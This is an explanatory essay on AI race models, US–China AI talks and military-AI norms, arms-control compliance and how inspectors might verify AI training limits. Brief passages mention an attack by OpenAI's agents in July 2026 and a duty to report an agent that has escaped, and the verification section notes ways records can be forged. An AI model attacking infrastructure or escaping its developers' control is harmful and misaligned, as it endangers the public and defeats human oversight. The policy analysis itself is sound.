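Whether developers speed up depends on how much they want to beat each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically, with *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

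A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε improves its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. On the other hand, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, at a cost of ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

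*s* = μ / (*en*)

The risk of disaster is 1 minus this figure, or zero if μ is at least *en*. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The risks below come from those formulas.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
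| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other and when skill matters more to the outcome. It is usually more dangerous when there are more teams. Teams are always safest when they don't know how they compare with their rivals, because a team that learns it is behind or only just ahead has a reason to skimp on safety.

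In the case where everyone knows everything, a leader can raise the risk of disaster by sharing its work. If the leader has safety *s* and a capability advantage of Δ, the runner-up can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, so it could expect at most *s* − Δ from winning. If it stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between them. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*. With an enmity of 1 and an advantage of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader gives its rival a technique that halves the advantage, its safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. This is the worst case for sharing a method, like RLHF, that also improves capabilities.

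A method that only reduces the score a team loses by adding safety has the opposite effect. Armstrong and colleagues do not work this case out, but it follows from their reasoning. If each unit of safety lowered a team's score by only half as much, the teams in the first column of results would choose twice as much safety, up to the maximum of 1. For two teams with *e* and μ both equal to 1, the risk would drop from 50 percent to zero. The model has no risk compensation because chance has fixed each team's capability, so a team cannot respond to the smaller loss by building a more powerful and more dangerous system.

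### Waiting, rushing and falling behind

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) allow for this possibility in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper. In their model, two states move through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period, a state has a fixed chance of reaching the next level, and then decides whether to use the technology or wait. It can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or, from the second level, a weaker one it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and can win without danger. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 after a disaster. Because *e* is less than 1, both states would rather lose than have a disaster.

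In one illustration, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts a level ahead of the other. If each use of the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20 percent, both states can wait to learn more. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind still waits. Below about 17 percent, both rush to use the most powerful version they have.

If a shared safety method reduces the risk of each use from 21 percent to 16 percent, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 percent to 17 percent, given the paper's other settings and assuming that the states behave as cautiously as the model allows. The overall risk rises because the method removes the states' reason for waiting, even though it makes each use safer. Even if the method cut the risk of each use to 5 percent, the lowest value in the illustration, the overall risk would still be slightly over 5 percent.

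This can happen only if the states were waiting to deploy. The public summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* limits the finding to competitors that are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. A safety improvement is more likely to help between bitter enemies that are already rushing. American and Chinese companies release models within months of each other, which looks more like rushing than waiting. But some developers hold back particular systems, as OpenAI did with its strongest hacking model, and better safeguards could lead them to release these sooner.

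Stafford and colleagues also disagree that a close race is always worse. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state has little chance of winning, it waits, and the danger increases as it catches up. If the states are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly capable, it gambles on an unsafe version because that is its only way to win, and the danger decreases as it catches up. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead makes the leader less safe when everyone knows everyone's capability. The results differ mainly because teams in that model choose a safety level once and have no time to learn, whereas states in the later model can wait.

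The two models can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether an American researcher should share a safety method with China. The answer depends on how hostile the states are and how far behind China is, but nobody can measure hostility on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The assumptions behind the race models

Both models assume that the winner of the race gains a decisive advantage. An AI system that leads the rankings for only two months is worth much less, and a company that expects another chance soon has less reason to risk everything on this one. The assumption is much closer to the truth if AI that can automate its own research would give its owner a lasting lead.

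More recent models treat competition as continuous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises one by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the danger of a disaster. The firms race indefinitely if the danger is low but not if it is high, which again suggests that a safety improvement could remove a reason for restraint. Slowing down together is also harder for them when capabilities are hidden. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that ignorance makes teams safer, but the teams in their model cannot make a deal, whereas firms trying to keep a deal need to know whether the other is keeping it too.

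Experiments provide a little evidence of how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind were more inclined to take unsafe shortcuts, and players also tended to answer an opponent's unsafe choices with their own. The first result fits Stafford and colleagues' prediction about a capable state that is behind, but it came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. An unsafe choice also endangered only the player who made it, so the experiment did not test whether people hold back when a disaster would harm everyone.

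The models also assume that a state is a single decision-maker that knows the risks. A safety method may improve a company's information as well as its protection. For example, a good test can reveal that an AI system is more dangerous than its developer believed. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a state that learned its risk was 21 percent rather than 16 percent would have a reason to wait. Tests and warnings should therefore cause less risk compensation than safeguards, unless they turn out to be reassuring.

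A leading state could also ask for something in return for its knowledge. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the lagging state gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. They named it after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects states that have promised not to build weapons. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping it. When the rewards of being first are high, though, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. A state that has almost caught up would be giving up a real chance of winning, and a leader very far ahead has little to fear from a race.

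## What rival governments have agreed on AI, and whether such norms hold

Since 2024 the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to leave nuclear decisions to people. None of these agreements includes inspections or penalties, and the two countries have never made a bargain like the one Stafford and Trager modelled.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

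American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as mostly "setting up the table". Chinese officials used it to object to American restrictions on China's AI industry, according to *Радио Китай*, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's summary of a Chinese radio report. The two sides signed nothing and did not hold a second round while Joe Biden was president.

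Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons in Lima that November. Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* notes that both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. An AI system could still alert a president to incoming missiles and recommend a response within minutes, and if the president followed it, a human would formally have made the decision.

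Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue between their governments. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue a few days later, but its remarks quoted in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development* did not confirm the protocol.

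The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) names the chairs as Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who runs economic policy. Neither is responsible for a military or an AI laboratory. During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a further exchange in November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI.

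Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that they have not said who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. The channel would also fail if one side did not answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

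Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him at length. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control. That account mentions no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out.

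Bessent's two phrases also differ in scope. A rule on "any military decisions" would cover a single drone strike, while a rule on "major military actions" might not. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or must confirm each attack. Trump spoke more loosely of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

| Meeting | What the governments announced | Where it is recorded | What it obliges them to do |
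|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views on AI risks | Separate accounts | Nothing |
| Lima, November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both written accounts | Keep a political promise that nobody checks |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A new dialogue | Officials' public remarks | Meet |
| Washington, September 2026 | Another session and an incident channel | Nearly identical written accounts | Meet and set up the channel, with no stated duty to use it |
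| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | An American official's interview | Unclear |

United Daily News reported that the next session would be on 27 November. Neither government seems to have published an account of it by early December. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang’s Beijing pivot* (2026).

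Researchers had proposed much of this beforehand. RAND recommended cooperation on incident reporting in 2025, a year before the governments agreed on a channel. But officials could also have drawn on the crisis hotline that Washington and Moscow have had since 1963, and the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave them a fresh reason to want one for AI. The announcements are too brief to include any distinctive detail or definition that could be traced to a particular proposal.

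Researchers' influence is easier to see in the agenda for the November session. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Researchers at companies and safety institutes developed that kind of testing, and a finance minister would hardly have raised it in 2022. The Americans probably had less influence on what Xi said in Shenzhen, since he had already called for AI to stay under human control in his July speech in Shanghai.

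### Military AI at the summits and the United Nations

Wider agreements on military AI have lost support among the strongest powers. In February 2023 the United States and China both endorsed a modest call to action at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed document that called for human control over nuclear weapons. In February 2026 only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its principles, and neither the United States nor China did. Russia has stayed outside the process.

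The United States launched its own Political Declaration on military AI at the first summit. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to test military AI thoroughly and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that passage before other states joined in November 2023. None of these documents is legally binding.

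The United Nations has discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a group of government experts had agreed on possible elements of a set of rules before the convention's November 2026 review conference, but not on whether the rules should be binding.

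The three powers took different positions at the conference.

- Russia led the opposition. It blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end, and no other state supported it, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.
- The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, as WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying the Guardian, says that diplomats nevertheless credited the American delegates with looking for a compromise.
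- China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to the same report.

China may give up very little by being open to a ban. In a 2018 paper, Chinese diplomats defined the weapons they wanted to restrict as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn and expand their own abilities. An army has little use for a weapon it cannot stop, so a ban based on this definition would affect almost no real projects.

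The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one state can hold up a decision. The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate for two more years of work on an instrument. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", and the parties settled on a weaker verb. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may still recommend a binding protocol. The Red Cross regretted the result and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN vote the month before.

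Those states could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, China and Russia joined neither treaty. The landmine ban still had some effect on the United States, which stopped deploying most of its mines and reduced its stocks. The Trump administration has since moved away from those limits.

The American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are all using more AI. In September 2026 the American defence secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. Antena 3 reports that American forces, which use AI to help choose targets, hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there. An analyst at the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an opponent. Ukrainian military intelligence said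 in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and choose targets by itself. Ukraine has an interest in publicising such claims. Experts cited by IBTimes UK said there was no evidence yet that anyone had used fully autonomous lethal weapons.

Nothing on this list would clearly break the Shenzhen understanding. American policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012, and the Pentagon has never read this as a ban on autonomous weapons. A person who approves 1,000 targets in a day, with perhaps a minute for each, has still been involved in every decision.

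### Two Soviet signatures in the spring of 1972

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. In May it signed the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Soviet leaders broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale and, with some exceptions, kept the other two agreements.

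The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In about 1973 the government founded Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. It employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Its former deputy director, Ken Alibek, later said that one plant in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime emergency.

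Foreign science contributed to this. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet molecular biologist, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering, then emerging in Western laboratories, would have military uses and that the country was falling behind. American biologists had published their work openly, with no intention of helping anyone build weapons. Many Soviet officials also assumed that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme, although President Nixon had ended it in 1969.

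In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and used its scientists to mislead Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon's officials to give up biological weapons. Meselson discussed the outbreak with Soviet doctors in the 1980s and found their explanation plausible. In 1992 he was able to investigate in Sverdlovsk, and his team showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day.

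Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it closed.

The limit on missile launchers was much easier to verify. Satellites could photograph silos and submarine yards, and both governments promised not to interfere with the satellites. When the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling old launchers in 1976, it admitted the delay in the joint commission that dealt with complaints, and then caught up. American satellites also found the illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk. But the 1972 agreement did not count warheads, which satellites could not see inside a missile. Both sides put several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals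 grew while they stayed within the limit.

### When a rival keeps its word

A simple inequality captures much of the difference. A government that cares only about its own advantage keeps an agreement if

*G* < *p* × *L*

where *G* is what it would gain by cheating, *p* is the chance that the other side finds out, and *L* is what it would then lose. Suppose that *G* is 10 and *L* is 40. If satellites have an 80 percent chance of finding a hidden missile silo, the expected loss is 32 and cheating does not pay. If outsiders have a 5 percent chance of recognising a weapons plant among vaccine factories, the expected loss is 2, and it does.

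The Biological Weapons Convention also made *L* small. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already destroyed its own stocks and did not threaten to rebuild them. By contrast, a Soviet leader who cheated on missiles could expect the Americans to build more of their own.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections good enough to reveal cheating may also show an enemy where to attack. A deal is possible only if some level of openness reassures one side without endangering the other. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention on roughly these grounds. American officials said it would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories and still miss a determined cheat.

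In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that limits are hardest to agree on when outsiders cannot easily tell military from civilian use and the technology is spread throughout the economy. AI has both properties. The same chips can run a customer-service assistant and, hours later, a system that plans cyberattacks.

Some limits hold without any inspection. In 1995 states agreed under the same UN convention to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company had been marketing such a weapon, and the Pentagon cancelled one it was developing. No army is known to have used blinding lasers systematically since then. Armies had other ways to disable an enemy, so *G* was small, and most people found the weapon repellent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth likewise argue that whether a ban lasts depends largely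 on the weapon's military value, and also on how clearly the ban defines what is forbidden.

On this evidence, a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches has a fair chance of holding, because few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war. A ban on autonomous drones would be much harder to keep. A drone that can choose its own target still works when an enemy jams its radio link, and adding that ability takes a software update that no satellite could detect.

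### How inspectors might check an AI agreement

Training a frontier model leaves larger physical traces than growing anthrax. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second and achieves perhaps 40 percent of that in training. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 30,000 of these chips about 96 days. Including cooling, they would draw around 40 megawatts, enough to power a small town.

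China's draft export rules use 10^26 operations as one of their thresholds for controlling a model, a number the United States used first. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above it, and an American rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models above it. The Trump administration withdrew both. The Chinese drafters could have chosen a different number, as the European Union did when it set 10^25 in its own law, so they may well have taken theirs from the Americans. That would be a clearer case of borrowing than anything in the summit announcements. A shared unit of measurement would also help anyone who later tried to write an agreement.

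Researchers have proposed several ways to check such a limit.

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Analysts already find and measure large data centres | Evidence of what the chips are computing |
| Registers of chips | A few manufacturers make nearly all advanced chips | Records of smuggled chips and of China's own production |
| Location checks | Optional software from Nvidia | Acceptance by Chinese buyers, and an equivalent for Chinese chips |
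| Re-running parts of a training run | Laboratory tests on small models | A version that works at full scale and resists forgery |
| Monitoring devices on the cables between chips | Designs | Tested devices that both governments trust |
| Inspectors and whistleblowers | Long experience with nuclear and chemical weapons | Any agreement to admit them to an AI company |

A location check uses the travel time of signals to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a question that takes the chip's secret key to answer, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the question, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip look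 farther away but cannot speed it up. The check fails if somebody extracts the key and answers from another machine.

Inspectors would not need to examine every chip in a declared data centre. If a company had secretly diverted a share *f* of its chips, the chance that a random sample of *n* would include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5 percent of a data centre's chips are diverted, a sample of 90 gives inspectors a 99 percent chance of finding at least one diverted chip, even if the building holds 100,000. This calculation does not cover a second data centre that the company never declared, and it assumes that inspectors can recognise misuse when they look at a chip.

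Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify compliance with rules on AI training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, including the data and the intermediate weights. Inspectors would pick some fingerprints at random, have a trusted computer repeat the corresponding stretches of training, and see if it reached the same weights. A false record would probably fail at least one of these checks, and repeating a small sample would take little computing power.

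The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so the inspectors must accept small discrepancies. Researchers have used that tolerance to forge records in an earlier scheme of this kind. A developer will also refuse to hand its data and weights to a rival's inspectors, so the check has to take place inside a machine that neither side can tamper with. No such machine yet exists that both Washington and Beijing would trust.

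In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues reviewed the whole field and described six largely independent approaches to verification, so that cheating missed by one could still be caught by another. These approaches use features built into chips, separate devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. The review concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against serious attack. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support the development of verification tools.

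Even perfect monitoring of large data centres would leave gaps. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents. The training took less than a thousandth of 10^26 operations, but it showed that a developer need not put all its chips in one building. Better methods also let developers get more from the same computing power, so a fixed threshold allows more capable models over time. And checks on training cannot show whether an officer approved a drone strike, which is what the Shenzhen understanding concerns.

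Politics may be the hardest part of using chips for inspection. China has to accept the inspection system, and a device designed to enforce export controls is a poor starting point. Members of Congress want to require location tracking in exported chips to stop smuggling. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip could be tracked or switched off remotely, which the company denied. Pakistani officials had the same fear about American locks for their warheads.

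### Talks, pressure and containment

Supporters of narrow talks want the United States and China to address problems that hurt both countries and can be handled without either slowing AI development. They do not expect an inspection treaty soon. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, gives the example of AI agents that break into sensitive infrastructure in the other country. Neither government would have an obvious way to prove it had not ordered such an attack, but a message within the hour might prevent retaliation and would give away very little.

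Among supporters of the talks, Abiri (2026) argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the Chinese and US governments should use the next sessions to discuss what a developer must do before releasing a system. This would draw on work that researchers in both countries have already published. Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Cooperation After Resuming Intergovernmental Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that keeping a channel open may itself reduce risk, a more modest claim but hard to test.

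Sceptics can reply that talks demand little of either side, and that there is no known case since 2024 of either giving anything up. A government can also suspend talks to put pressure on the other. In July 2024 China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. A dialogue that officials can cancel whenever relations are bad may be unavailable in the kind of crisis it was meant for.

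Those who prefer pressure want the United States to stay as far ahead as possible. Bessent told CNBC that having American laboratories at the frontier was the best defence against attacks using "dangerous" Chinese models. Export controls serve this aim by limiting China's computing power, which slows its developers whether or not they care about safety. A larger lead could also give American companies time to test their models without being overtaken, but only if they used the time that way, and President Trump has shown little interest in making them do so. After the September summit, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

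The United States can put pressure on China and negotiate with it at the same time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to approve talks, though Chan thought an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Washington might also be able to trade looser chip limits for a Chinese safety commitment. It has not publicly offered this so far, so nobody knows what such an offer would achieve.

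Beijing objects that American concern about safety is a cover for holding China back. It raised American restrictions at the first meeting in Geneva. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from renting advanced American chips in other countries, and the change took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. On 1 December China's commerce ministry listed this rule among American measures meant to suppress the country's AI development, in a statement reported by United Daily News' *美政府示警大陸投資風險* (2026). The ministry also complained that the US Treasury, Bessent's department, had imposed sanctions on a Chinese AI startup for alleged theft of trade secrets.

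In September 2022, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later, the United States imposed its first broad controls on chip exports to China. Some of the Americans who warn most loudly about AI, including Anthropic's leaders, also campaign for those controls, so a Chinese official has reason to ask whether a safety proposal from them would mainly slow China down.

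The objection does not show that the risks are invented. Chinese institutes, using their own tests, have found dangerous capabilities in Chinese models, and Beijing has cited human control as a reason for restricting its own exports. The objection is strongest against proposals that would bind China more tightly than the United States. A cap on total computing power at today's levels, for example, would preserve the American advantage. A duty to test models before release, or to report an agent that has escaped, would apply equally to both countries. American researchers who want Beijing to consider their proposals can improve their chances by proposing rules that would also bind their own government, and then asking Washington to adopt them first.
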